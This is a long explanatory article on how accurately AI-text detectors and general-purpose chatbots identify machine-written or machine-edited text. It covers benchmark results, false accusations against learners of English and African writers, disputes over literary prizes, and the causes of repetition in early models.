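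Version 3.1 of Pangram used this method (Pangram, 2026). It split a document into sections, called windows, and gave each a score and one of four labels: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. The company admitted that the boundaries between labels were "more of an art than a science", according to the technology news site The Decoder. The free version used only two of these labels, showing lightly assisted text as human-written and moderately assisted text as AI-generated. A teacher using the free version could therefore conclude that a chatbot had written all of a student's text when the student had only had moderate help.

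Pangram 4 came out in July 2026. According to the *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), it is better at finding where human text gives way to AI text and at recognizing AI help spread throughout a passage. Desai and colleagues report that Pangram uses soft n-gram matching, which compares short sequences of words and allows for near-matches, to set how much editing makes a text "AI-assisted".

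The assistance score in Pangram 4 combines two probabilities. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* gives the formula:

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

If the network gives a text a 70% probability of being AI-generated and 30% of being human, the score is 0.7. If it gives 50% for AI-generated, 40% for AI-assisted and 10% for human, the score is also 0.7. The first text is probably all AI or all human, while the second may well be AI-assisted. A text that is certainly AI-assisted scores 0.5, which a teacher could easily misread as an equal chance of being human or AI.

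The label on a sentence also depends on the text around it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes tests in which Pangram labeled the same sentences differently when only the surrounding text changed. In another test, Pangram 4.1 rated a 2024 journal article as 93% human. The article openly included passages by ChatGPT, some of them in sections that Pangram labeled human with high confidence. It also contained a good deal of human writing, so the overall figure isn't absurd. Still, Pangram's highlighting of a sentence doesn't establish who wrote it.

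### Asking a general-purpose model

In May 2026, after critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story. Many people mocked the magazine, and ChatGPT had indeed failed as a detector in a 2023 test by Liu and colleagues. Desai and colleagues argue that the newest models match trained detectors, so *Granta* asked only a few months too early.

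This approach needs only a prompt, not training examples or access to probabilities. Desai and colleagues asked each model to list features of the text. For each feature, the model had to copy a passage, label the feature as pointing to a person or an AI, rate its strength and explain why. The model then weighed the evidence, named the deciding factors, and estimated how much of the wording and how much of the ideas came from AI. They counted an estimate of 0.5 or more as a verdict that the text was AI-generated.

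GPT-6.1 Sol was better at recognizing that a person had supplied the ideas for a text worded by a model when it had to give its observations before its verdict rather than after. Its accuracy on this task rose by more than ten percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1.

A prompt can also tell a model what to look for. One prompt in *READER* (2026) lists features that suggest AI, including "repetition with shallow paraphrase", and asks for a verdict with a short rationale. If the rationale mentions repetition, that may only reflect the prompt, so it isn't independent evidence that AI text is repetitive.

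This method appeals to teachers mainly because it gives written reasons, so they can check a quoted passage against the essay. Desai and colleagues found that different models mostly cited the same evidence. For instance, they cited hedged claims as a sign of AI wording and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. The models agreed less about which piece of evidence was decisive.

But a convincing reason may have had little effect on the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that the text must be older than language models because of a date in it. Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. If the dates had mattered, many verdicts should have changed. For each of the three strong models they tested, at most four verdicts changed on either wording or ideas, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

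Weaker models were easier to mislead. The same change of dates led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to switch 29 of its verdicts on the source of the ideas to AI. In a separate sample, it wrongly attributed the wording of about 14% of fully human documents to AI, while the leading models made almost no such mistakes.

The strong models seem to lose less accuracy on unfamiliar text. On 200 stories that people published or models generated after the detectors' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. A school using this method would still have to check which model its software uses, since a cheaper one could give equally fluent reasons for a much less reliable verdict.

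## How accurate are automatic detectors now?

OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was not accurate enough. Other tools also did poorly in early comparisons. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li) found that seven academic detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, performed poorly on unfamiliar text at a fixed false positive rate.

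The best detectors are now far more accurate, at least when a text is written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. They catch about 97% of AI texts and flag almost no human ones. These figures come from benchmarks, collections of texts of known origin that researchers use to compare detectors. Student essays make up only a small part of the largest benchmark.

### Commercial detectors in 2025

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and an open-source one, a version of RoBERTa trained to recognize text from GPT-2. Both researchers work at the University of Chicago and declare no financial interest in the results.

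They gathered 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. None were student essays. Average length ranged from about 80 words for the product reviews to 970 for the novel excerpts. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length.

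Each detector gives a text a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the errors when any score above 0.5 counts as AI. The miss rate depended on which model wrote the text, so the last column gives the lowest and highest rates.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
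| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed very little because it called nearly everything AI. OriginalityAI had the opposite problem and missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts.

Many of OriginalityAI's errors came from the threshold. Jabarian and Imas found the threshold that best separated human from AI text for each detector and each kind of writing. For OriginalityAI on novels it was 0.003, so a score of 0.01, which looks clearly human, was a sign of AI. With these thresholds, OriginalityAI missed at most 4.5% of any model's texts in any genre, GPTZero at most 7% and Pangram at most 2%. But Jabarian and Imas knew which texts were AI-generated when they chose the thresholds, which a school using a detector would not. They also measured the errors on those same texts, so these results are somewhat flattering.

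### Fixing the false positive rate first

A detector may miss less AI text only because it flags more text overall, including more human writing. To compare detectors fairly, Jabarian and Imas suggest that the user first decide how many false positives to tolerate, a limit they call a policy cap. The user then sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap, and the best detector is the one that misses the least AI text.

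Suppose a school has 1,000 essays that it knows students wrote, and it caps false positives at 0.5%, or five essays. It runs a detector on all 1,000, finds the sixth-highest score, say 0.62, and flags only essays that score above that. It does the same for a second detector, whose threshold might be 0.91. Each detector now flags at most five of the student essays, and the school tries both on AI-generated essays.

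Pangram was the only detector in the study that caught nearly all the AI text while wrongly flagging no more than 0.5% of human text. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did much better when that limit was raised to 1%. For a university that checks 10,000 human-written essays a year, the higher limit would mean accepting up to 100 false accusations instead of 50.

Jabarian and Imas also tried capping the share of human passages wrongly flagged as AI at 0.01%, and Pangram still missed only about 1% of most models' texts. But the sample had only 1,992 human passages, so even one mistake would have been a rate of 0.05%, and Pangram could meet the cap only by making none. That is a good result, but the sample is too small to establish an error rate of one in 10,000.

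Passages under 50 words were harder to classify. On short restaurant reviews, the false positive rate reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, and OriginalityAI gave no score for some of these reviews. After the rewriting tool StealthGPT disguised AI text, GPTZero missed about half or more of most kinds, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

A product's error rates can change a lot from one test to the next. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran the same three commercial detectors on blogs, fiction and science writing. The Decoder reported that none of them missed more than 0.7% of ordinary AI text, and that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. OriginalityAI flagged 19, or 3.8%. A year earlier, OriginalityAI had flagged almost no human text but missed a lot of AI text. The texts and probably the software were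 different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the change is what one would expect if the company had lowered its threshold for flagging text as AI.

### General-purpose models catch up

In December 2026 Desai and colleagues published a much larger comparison, which included general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini. They combined 24 public datasets of news, fiction, peer reviews, web pages, student essays and other writing. They removed documents of unclear origin and those for which at least one model gave no answer, which left 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words.

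Ten general-purpose models judged every document, using the prompt that asks for evidence before a verdict. The table compares four of them with Pangram 4.1 on wording. The last column covers 9,687 English documents that Desai and colleagues trusted were written by people.

| Detector | Fully AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 1 |
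| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | about 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | about 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | about 210 |

The difference between Pangram's zero errors and Gemini's one is too small to mean anything, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Pangram could still wrongly flag human texts occasionally. If it did so for 3 in every 10,000, a sample of this size would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Its true error rate is therefore unlikely to be much above 0.03%, which is far below the 0.5% cap.

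Desai and colleagues left 2,002 supposedly human documents out of the false positive count. They excluded everything not in English, because they suspected that some of it involved machine translation. They also excluded faulty web pages, such as older articles with AI-written summaries attached. These reasons are sensible, but GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 5% of the excluded documents, by a rough calculation from the published rates, compared with 0.1% of those that remained. If people wrote some of the excluded documents it flagged, the detectors are more prone to false positives outside English than the table suggests.

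In the same data, Gemini 4 Carbon at its normal setting caught 91.8% of all text with AI wording, including human writing that a model had edited, and wrongly flagged one human text. Allowing a false positive rate of up to 1% would raise the share caught to 94.6%, but could increase the number of human texts wrongly flagged to as many as 97. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash normally has a false positive rate of 2.15%, and lowering that to 1% would cut the share of AI text it catches from 83% to 62%.

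### Two years of improvement

To see how quickly general-purpose models had improved, Desai and colleagues gave a sample of 860 documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. They gave each model one score for identifying who had written the words and another for identifying who had supplied the ideas.

The sample covered all four combinations of human or AI wording with human or AI ideas. Each combination counted for a quarter of the score, however many documents it contained, so a model that always answered "human" would score 50% on wording, 50% on ideas, and 25% on getting both right.

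| Model | Released | Wording | Ideas | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 94% | 92% | 86% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

GPT-4o was therefore little better than a model that gave the same answer every time. People who tried asking a chatbot in 2024 whether a text was AI-generated were right to conclude that the method was useless at the time.

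Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It was slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on ideas, although it came out ten months later. Across 61 of the models, detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of ability. As far as the study shows, nobody trained these models specifically as detectors, so they seem to have improved at this task mainly because they improved in general.

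Newer releases aren't always more accurate, though. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, got both answers right 83% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. A school that relies on a chatbot to detect AI-generated text would need to test it again after each update.

Wording scores of 94% are lower than the near-perfect results above, and most of the errors come from human writing that a model had edited. Claude Fable 5.2 made no mistakes on the human-worded texts in the sample and identified 96.5% of the fully AI-generated ones. For texts that expressed human ideas in AI wording, it was right 81% of the time. Pangram has no score for that group because it defines AI-edited text differently.

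### How well can a detector judge ideas?

The scores for ideas are less certain because a quarter of each score depends on just 50 documents. These are Rajendhran and colleagues' stories, which people wrote from outlines of AI-generated stories, and they are the only texts in the collection with AI ideas and human wording.

Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the AI ideas in 49 of the 50 short stories, while Gemini 4 Argon, released a month earlier, recognized 15. Overall, Fable scored 97% on ideas and Argon 80%. Without those stories, both would score 96%, so the gap is weak evidence of which model would do better on essays.

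For a teacher, the equivalent is a student who gets a plan from a chatbot and then writes the essay unaided. Judging from Fable's score, detectors might be able to recognize such an essay, but this study didn't test them on a real one.

How well a model judges who supplied a text's ideas also depends on the prompt. Desai and colleagues tried four prompts with GPT-6.1 Sol on a separate set of about 5,500 documents. When they simply asked who had supplied the ideas, the model wrongly attributed 22.9% of the human ideas to AI. That fell to 2.2% when the prompt included definitions and a structured list of evidence, and asked about the wording at the same time. Accuracy on wording rose only from 88.3% to 89.8%. A teacher who types a one-line question into a chatbot shouldn't expect to match the published results on who supplied the ideas.

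### Text that the models can't have seen

Many of the 24 datasets were public before developers finished training the newest models, so the training data may have included some of the answers. To check this, Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American news articles and op-eds published on November 10 and 11, 2026, after every model in the check had been released.

Nobody knew for certain who had written these articles, so the models' labels were compared with Pangram's. Pangram labeled 812 articles human and 188 AI. The leading models matched its labels on 93% to 98% of the articles, but labeling every article human would have matched on 81%.

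Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 each labeled more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram had identified as AI-generated as human. The leading models also labeled as AI between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram had identified as human. Either Pangram missed some AI text, or the models mistook human writing for AI more often than they had with older writing. The study can't show which, because it didn't establish how each article was written.

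Opus 5.5 correctly identified the origin of the wording in 98.7% of the 200 recent stories mentioned earlier, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 96.5%. Accuracy on older texts therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from memorized answers, at least for fiction.

In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors at recognizing AI wording, according to Desai and colleagues. The testers used private writing samples, which should also rule out memorization. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists the test, published on September 30, 2026 as "Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?" The title refers to an argument that general methods with enough computing power eventually beat specialized ones.

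### How independent is the evidence?

Bradley Emi, one of the December 2026 study's twelve authors, works at Pangram, which also gave the project free credits. He and his co-author Jenna Russell helped write Pangram 4's technical report. A third author works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

These ties call for caution, particularly where Pangram's own verdicts serve as the reference. But the main conclusion works against Pangram's interests, because it suggests that customers could get similar accuracy from a general-purpose model at a much lower price. Jabarian and Imas, who declare no such ties, had also found that Pangram's false positive rate was close to zero.

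Pangram did well in all three tests, but the tests are not fully independent. The 24 datasets include 1,984 texts from Jabarian and Imas and 789 from Epoch AI, although most of the 36,427 documents came from elsewhere.

### Detectors on student essays

At least 3,960 of the documents in the large comparison are student essays or AI versions of them. Desai and colleagues publish separate accuracy figures for fiction but not for essays, so readers have to work out the accuracy on essays indirectly.

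The collection contains 1,316 human essays from two datasets, half of them by learners of English. None of the reasons for excluding documents from the false positive count seems to apply to these essays, so they were probably among the 9,687 that were counted. If so, Pangram flagged none of them and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged at most one. By the same reasoning as before, Pangram's false positive rate on such essays is unlikely to be much above 0.2%. No similar calculation is possible for the share of AI-generated essays it caught.

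The other dataset comes from *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025). It starts with 916 essays written before ChatGPT by American school students, students at British universities and users of an online essay forum, with longer texts cut to at most 320 words. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, then produced more than 12,500 versions, drawing to varying degrees on the student's own work.

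| Level | How the essay was made |
|---|---|
| Human | The student wrote it alone |
| Improve-Human | A model corrected the student's grammar and style |
| Rewrite-Human | A model rewrote the student's essay but kept the content |
| Summary | A model wrote it from a summary of the student's essay |
| Task and Summary | A model received the summary and the question |
| Task | A model received only the question |
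| Rewrite-LLM | A second model rewrote an AI-generated essay |
| Humanize | A paraphrasing program disguised an AI-generated essay |

A school can choose which levels to prohibit based on its own rules. One school might forbid everything below the first row, while another might allow a model to correct or rewrite a student's draft.

Gehring and Paaßen tested four academic detectors, including DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and a version of RoBERTa. They always tested RoBERTa on essays from a different source than its training essays. When RoBERTa only had to distinguish human essays from ones a model had written from the question alone, it caught 99.8% of the AI essays while wrongly flagging 5% of the human essays.

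When the acceptable essays included drafts that a model had corrected or rewritten, the detectors caught far fewer of the forbidden essays at the same false positive rate, in many cases almost none. Gehring and Paaßen conclude that such tools can't reliably enforce rules that allow some help from AI. None of the four detectors was a commercial product, so these results don't show how Pangram or GPTZero would have done.

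### From error rates to accusations

The table applies three of these results to the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-generated. Pangram had no false positives in the large comparison, so the 0.2% rate used for it here is deliberately pessimistic.

| Detector | AI essays flagged | Innocent essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 97 | 2 | 98% |
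| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93 | 19 | 83% |
| RoBERTa, at a 5% false positive rate | 100 | 45 | 69% |

A flag from Pangram would be strong evidence of AI writing under these conditions. RoBERTa catches the most AI essays of the three detectors, but nearly a third of its flags would be false.

However, the conditions favor the detectors because each essay is either all AI or all human, the AI essays answer a plain request, and nobody has tried to disguise anything. The rates for Pangram and DeepSeek cover many kinds of writing, not just essays.

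The human essays are also old. Those that Gehring and Paaßen used all predate ChatGPT, and the British ones were written before 2004. Their age guarantees that no chatbot wrote them, but students who now read AI-generated text every day may have picked up some of its patterns. If so, detectors could wrongly flag today's essays more often than those in the benchmarks. Testing this would require recent essays that students wrote under supervision, without access to a chatbot.

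## When do detectors wrongly accuse or miss?

The best detectors flag almost no human writing on benchmarks, but that average can hide a much higher error rate for some groups of writers. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 texts by native English speakers and 1 in 20 by learners. On a benchmark of 10,000 human texts, 50 of them by learners, it would make three or four mistakes, an error rate of about 0.04%. A teacher with a class of 20 learners could still expect an average of one false accusation per assignment.

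### Learners of English

Early detectors were even worse for learners. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran 91 TOEFL essays, all written by people, through seven popular detectors. *The Students Writing in Their Third Language*, by johanosteyn, reports that the detectors flagged 61.22% of the essays as AI-generated. This must be an average over the seven detectors, because no whole number of essays out of 91 gives that percentage. The same detectors were almost always right on essays by native speakers, according to *Catching the wrong students* (2026) by HEPI, a British higher education think tank.

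THISDAY's *The Invisible Gavel* (2026) attributes the gap to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. An English learner might write "The city is very big" where a more fluent writer would write "The city sprawls". A model might give "big" a 20% probability after "The city is very", but give "sprawls" only 0.1% after "The city". The learner's sentence is easier to predict, so a detector that flags low perplexity is more likely to mistake it for a machine's.

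Even in 2023, this didn't happen with every detector and every set of essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the 500 essays by Chinese learners that Liu and colleagues gave it that year. *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that GPTZero says it stopped using perplexity as its detection method in autumn 2023. In 2026, however, Epoch AI still described GPTZero as relying on perplexity. Pangram does not use perplexity.

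The leading detectors now seem to treat learners much more fairly. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 made no mistakes on the human texts, about 650 of which were probably essays by learners. If so, its true error rate on such essays is unlikely to be much above 0.5%. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero, like Pangram, labeled very few of one program's admissions essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". Judging from the published rates, more than half of the program's applicants in 2025 were international, so the older essays probably include many by non-native writers.

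Other detectors may still misjudge non-native English writing. Brinsa notes that cheaper ones still rely on perplexity, and The Brighter Side of News' *AI has a hidden bias against non-native English authors, study finds* describes research in which detectors misidentified non-native academic writing. A school with many international students should test its own detector on learners' essays before relying on Pangram's test results.

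### The dispute over African writers

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a story called "The Blue Fighter". *The Atlantic* then reported that Pangram had labeled all of the story AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. In November the prize's organizers cleared Kundizeza after interviews and an analysis of the metadata in drafts of the story (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

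By then other Black authors had faced similar accusations, and some people blamed the detectors. Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* discusses Jerry Falade, a Nigerian novelist whose agents withdrew a manuscript after it had reportedly drawn an offer of more than $2 million. Falade denies using AI and says racial bias shaped the response. The article argues that schools in former British colonies taught a formal, correct and carefully structured English, with words such as "whilst" and "amongst", and that people now mistake this English for a machine's. Olang' (2025), in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, had made a similar complaint after someone sent back a proposal and asked for "a more human touch".

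If detectors mistake the English that African writers learned at school for AI text, they should also flag what those writers published before chatbots were common. Whitcomb (2026) reports in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* that a blogger called Cremieux ran 150 *Pan African Review* articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none. The share of articles it flagged began to rise in 2024 and was much higher in 2025 and 2026. Schooling can't explain the rise, because the writers' schooling didn't change in 2024.

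Pangram could have passed this test unfairly by training on the older articles. Its chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that it had not, though he has an interest in saying so. With only 150 articles, a true error rate of up to about 2% could also produce no flags. The later flags don't show that any particular author cheated, since some may have used AI only for polishing.

*Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* (Chakrabarty, 2026) applied the same idea to Kundizeza. Pangram rated two of Kundizeza's earlier stories, from 2018 and 2021, as 100% human. If Pangram had simply misread Kundizeza's style, it would probably have flagged those too. But two stories are a small sample, a writer's style can change in five years, and Pangram may have trained on the old stories. Chakrabarty also dismisses the Stanford result on the mistaken grounds that it predates GPTZero,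 which Liu and colleagues tested in 2023.

*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone ran every winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize since 2012 through Pangram, which found at least some AI use in three stories. Kejera calls AI detectors biased against "non-standard" English. But the prize has five regional winners a year, which makes about 75 stories, and four of its five regions are Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific. A detector with a strong bias against writers from those regions should have flagged far more than three.

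Pangram therefore probably does not have a large general bias. This does little to help Olang', whose accuser was a person who thought the prose sounded like ChatGPT.

### When a model polishes a human draft

Chakrabarty wondered whether Kundizeza had edited the story with Grammarly, a writing tool that now includes generative AI. That was only a guess, but many writers use such tools, and there is no agreed way for detectors to label text edited with them.

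Whether a detector is right about an essay that AI has lightly edited depends on the rule used to judge it. If a student writes a 500-word essay and a chatbot changes ten of the words, Desai and colleagues would count the wording as AI, Pangram would probably call the essay human, and a school that allows grammar correction would consider it the student's own work.

Desai and colleagues' scores on polished and rewritten human texts reflect this problem. The six strongest models judged the wording correctly 77% to 81% of the time, while four open-weight models were correct only 51% to 62% of the time. A wrong answer means the model called the wording human, as many people would for the most lightly edited texts.

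*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had a model lightly edit abstracts of academic papers, then ran the original and edited versions through Pangram and GPTZero. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

| Lightly edited abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–2015 | 64% | 38% |
| Originals from 2023–2025 | 80% | 49% |

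The paper treats these flags as false positives because people wrote the abstracts and guidelines allow that kind of editing. Under Desai and colleagues' definition, the same flags would be correct, so GPTZero's lower numbers would be the worse result. The detectors also flagged 9% to 15% of the unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but some of their authors may have used AI.

Rewriting AI-generated text lowers some detectors' catch rates, so the paper argues that honest editing currently carries more risk of punishment than deliberate evasion.

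A "mixed" label is weaker evidence than an "AI" label. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's error rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when they counted "mixed" labels as AI use and also accepted lower-confidence verdicts. Pangram's error rate was also much higher when "mixed" labels were included. No chatbot had helped with these essays, so disagreement over definitions can't explain the errors.

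Pangram's CEO, Spero, says its detector struggles most with AI drafts that people have revised, according to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text*. He expects text written without any AI to score 100% human, but says that text written entirely by AI may score below 100% AI. He was responding to the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who had discussed a subject with a chatbot before writing a post about it and rejected Pangram's finding that parts of the post might be AI-generated. Spero conceded that bullet points in the post may have raised the score. A student who makes notes with a chatbot and then writes the essay unaided could face a similar dispute.

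### Short passages taken from longer texts

Checking only the most suspicious paragraph of an essay may give a very different result from checking the whole essay. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) reports that a reader ran about 300 words of an old blog post through Pangram, which called the passage 100% AI with high confidence. deBoer, who says the post contains no AI writing, then submitted the full post of about 5,000 words, and Pangram called it 100% human with high confidence. When deBoer split the flagged passage into smaller pieces, Pangram could call those human too.

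We have only deBoer's word that a human wrote the passage. But the two verdicts contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, whoever wrote it.

Short texts give a detector less evidence, but Pangram's published error rates for them are low. According to figures Whitcomb quotes from its technical report, Pangram wrongly flags about 0.02% of human texts of 50 to 99 words and misses about 1.5% of AI texts of that length. DeBoer's experience is less unlikely than these rates suggest, because they apply to a text chosen without regard to its score, and a hostile reader can keep trying passages until one is flagged.

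Pangram claims to misidentify AI use in 1 of 24,000 cases, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). A blogger with 1,000 posts of 5,000 words each has published nearly 17,000 passages of 300 words. If the claimed rate applied to each passage separately, someone who checked them all would have about an even chance of finding at least one false flag. A teacher who tests every paragraph a student has handed in also raises the chance of a false flag with each test.

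Checking only whole documents reduces this risk but can miss a short AI passage in a long human text. A teacher who checks a suspicious paragraph should at least check the full essay too, and doubt both results if they conflict.

### The *Moby-Dick* test

For a client project, Brinsa ran all of *Moby-Dick* through Pangram. Melville published the novel in 1851, so any AI flag on it is a mistake. Pangram did not accept the whole book in one scan, so Brinsa tested it in blocks and added up the results. Overall, Pangram flagged 44% of the book as AI.

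Brinsa cautions that this number depends on the size of the blocks, where they began and how the results were combined. Dividing the text differently might have given a quite different total, as deBoer's experience suggests. The result is still evidence that Pangram can misclassify a large amount of text whose origin nobody disputes.

The *Moby-Dick* result can't show how often Pangram is wrong about other writing, because it comes from one peculiar book, with a sermon, passages laid out as a play and long chapters on whale anatomy. Larger tests have given very different results. Pangram flagged none of the novel excerpts that Jabarian and Imas tested. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before AI text was common. An open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%, so the pages were not easy for every detector.

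Some detectors do mistake famous texts for AI writing. Pan African Review reports that ZeroGPT rated the Declaration of Independence as 97.93% AI-generated in a 2024 test. But the usual explanation, that memorized text has low perplexity, doesn't apply to Pangram. Since *Moby-Dick* is free online, anyone with a Pangram account could repeat Brinsa's test with several block sizes. Until someone does, the 44% is better treated as a sign of a possible weakness than as an error rate.

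Brinsa also wrote a new passage, using only Grammarly to fix typos and punctuation, and Pangram labeled it 100% AI. This may be a plain false positive, but the evidence is Brinsa's own account. A grammar checker with generative AI could also have changed more than Brinsa noticed.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. A Pangram report on the story soon spread online. *Stylometric Summer*, by anotherpanacea, says Pangram had labeled twelve consecutive 400-word chunks as AI-generated, all with high confidence. *Granta* consulted Claude, but the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to use detectors. Its director-general, Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that giving unpublished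 fiction to an AI checker would raise concerns about consent and artistic ownership. Those concerns are a good reason not to scan thousands of entries, but they hardly apply to a story that *Granta* had already published.

The foundation also argued that detectors can't provide conclusive evidence on their own. It spent a month interviewing all the regional winners about how they had worked, and examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On June 22, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was satisfied none of them had used AI to write their stories. Tashfia (2026) reported in *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* that Nazir was cleared and then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries.

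The twelve flags are weaker evidence than they may appear because they all concern one story by one writer. If something in the style caused Pangram to misclassify the first chunk, it would probably do the same in the other eleven. The foundation had evidence of how the story developed, which no detector has, but its statement describes that evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders have to trust the foundation's judgment.

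After the verdict, Scroll.in reported that *Granta* will no longer publish the prize's regional winners. The foundation stood by its review but postponed opening the 2027 competition until January to reconsider its entry rules, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize*.

### What should count besides a score

According to Pan African Review, Turnitin says its own AI detector can flag human writing as AI-generated and miss text that AI did write, so its reports should not be the only basis for action against a student.

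In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, published summaries of four complaints against universities over accusations of AI use. It upheld three at least in part, and three involved international or second-language students, according to HEPI, which sees the cases as the predictable result of unreliable tools. But four published cases can't show how common such mistakes are, and a university can lose because its procedure was unfair even if the student did use AI.

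Many schools also have to decide whether the AI use they find was allowed. Gehring and Paaßen report that most institutions permit slight help, such as grammar correction, but usually forbid students to have AI do the whole task. If a detector also flags permitted editing, its result doesn't prove that a student broke the rules.

The Caine Prize will now require AI declarations from publishers who submit stories and from all shortlisted writers, along with a policy on AI use. Clear rules should help honest writers who are unsure whether they may use a grammar checker. But a declaration won't settle a dispute by itself. The Commonwealth prize's shortlisted writers had all stated that they used no AI, but this didn't prevent the accusations.

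Pan African Review recommends that investigators look at document histories, drafts, research files and correspondence, and give the writer a chance to respond. It also recommends that they distinguish using AI for spell-checking and brainstorming from using it to generate whole chapters. Some detection products can record a document's history or replay the writing process, but Brinsa points out that this evidence is separate from the classifier's score.

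Drafts can show how an essay changed, and an interview can show whether the student understands its argument. Neither is conclusive, since a student can type out a chatbot's answer and study it before the interview. An honest student may have written the essay in one sitting and kept no drafts, so a school that plans to rely on drafts should tell students before they start.

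## Does repetition still mark the text of newer models?

Newer models rarely fall into the loops that made some early machine text easy to recognize. Whether they still repeat themselves more than people do depends on the kind of repetition. Their vocabulary can be more varied than a person's, but their sentences still follow a fairly small set of patterns. Researchers have hardly measured how often newer models restate an idea in different words, the kind of repetition Dou and colleagues stressed in 2022.

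### Why early models got stuck

A model learns from text in which a name or phrase that has come up once often comes up again, so it assigns a higher probability to phrases that have already appeared. Holtzman and colleagues showed that each repetition makes the next one more probable.

Suppose a model has written "She poured the tea" several times and now gives each of the sentence's four tokens, in turn, a 90% probability. A program that always takes the most likely token will write the sentence again. That makes another copy even more likely, so the loop never ends. A program that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities will eventually draw a different one and leave the loop. At 90% per token, it has a 66% chance of completing one more copy (0.9⁴), but only about a 1.5% chance of completing ten in a row.

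Drawing tokens at random is less likely to break a loop once the loop is well established. If the probability of each token in a four-token phrase has risen to 99%, the chance that the phrase repeats ten more times is about 67%.

### What reduced the loops

The best-supported cause is the decoding settings. In Dou and colleagues' tests, more randomness alone cut GPT-3's redundant text from 29% to 2%.

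The settings can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues used the same range of temperatures for four OpenAI models, yet the stronger ones wrote far fewer repetitive essays. All four had some training in following instructions, so that training alone didn't prevent repetition in the weaker ones. The models also differed in size, training data and how OpenAI had refined them, so the comparison can't show which of these differences reduced repetition.

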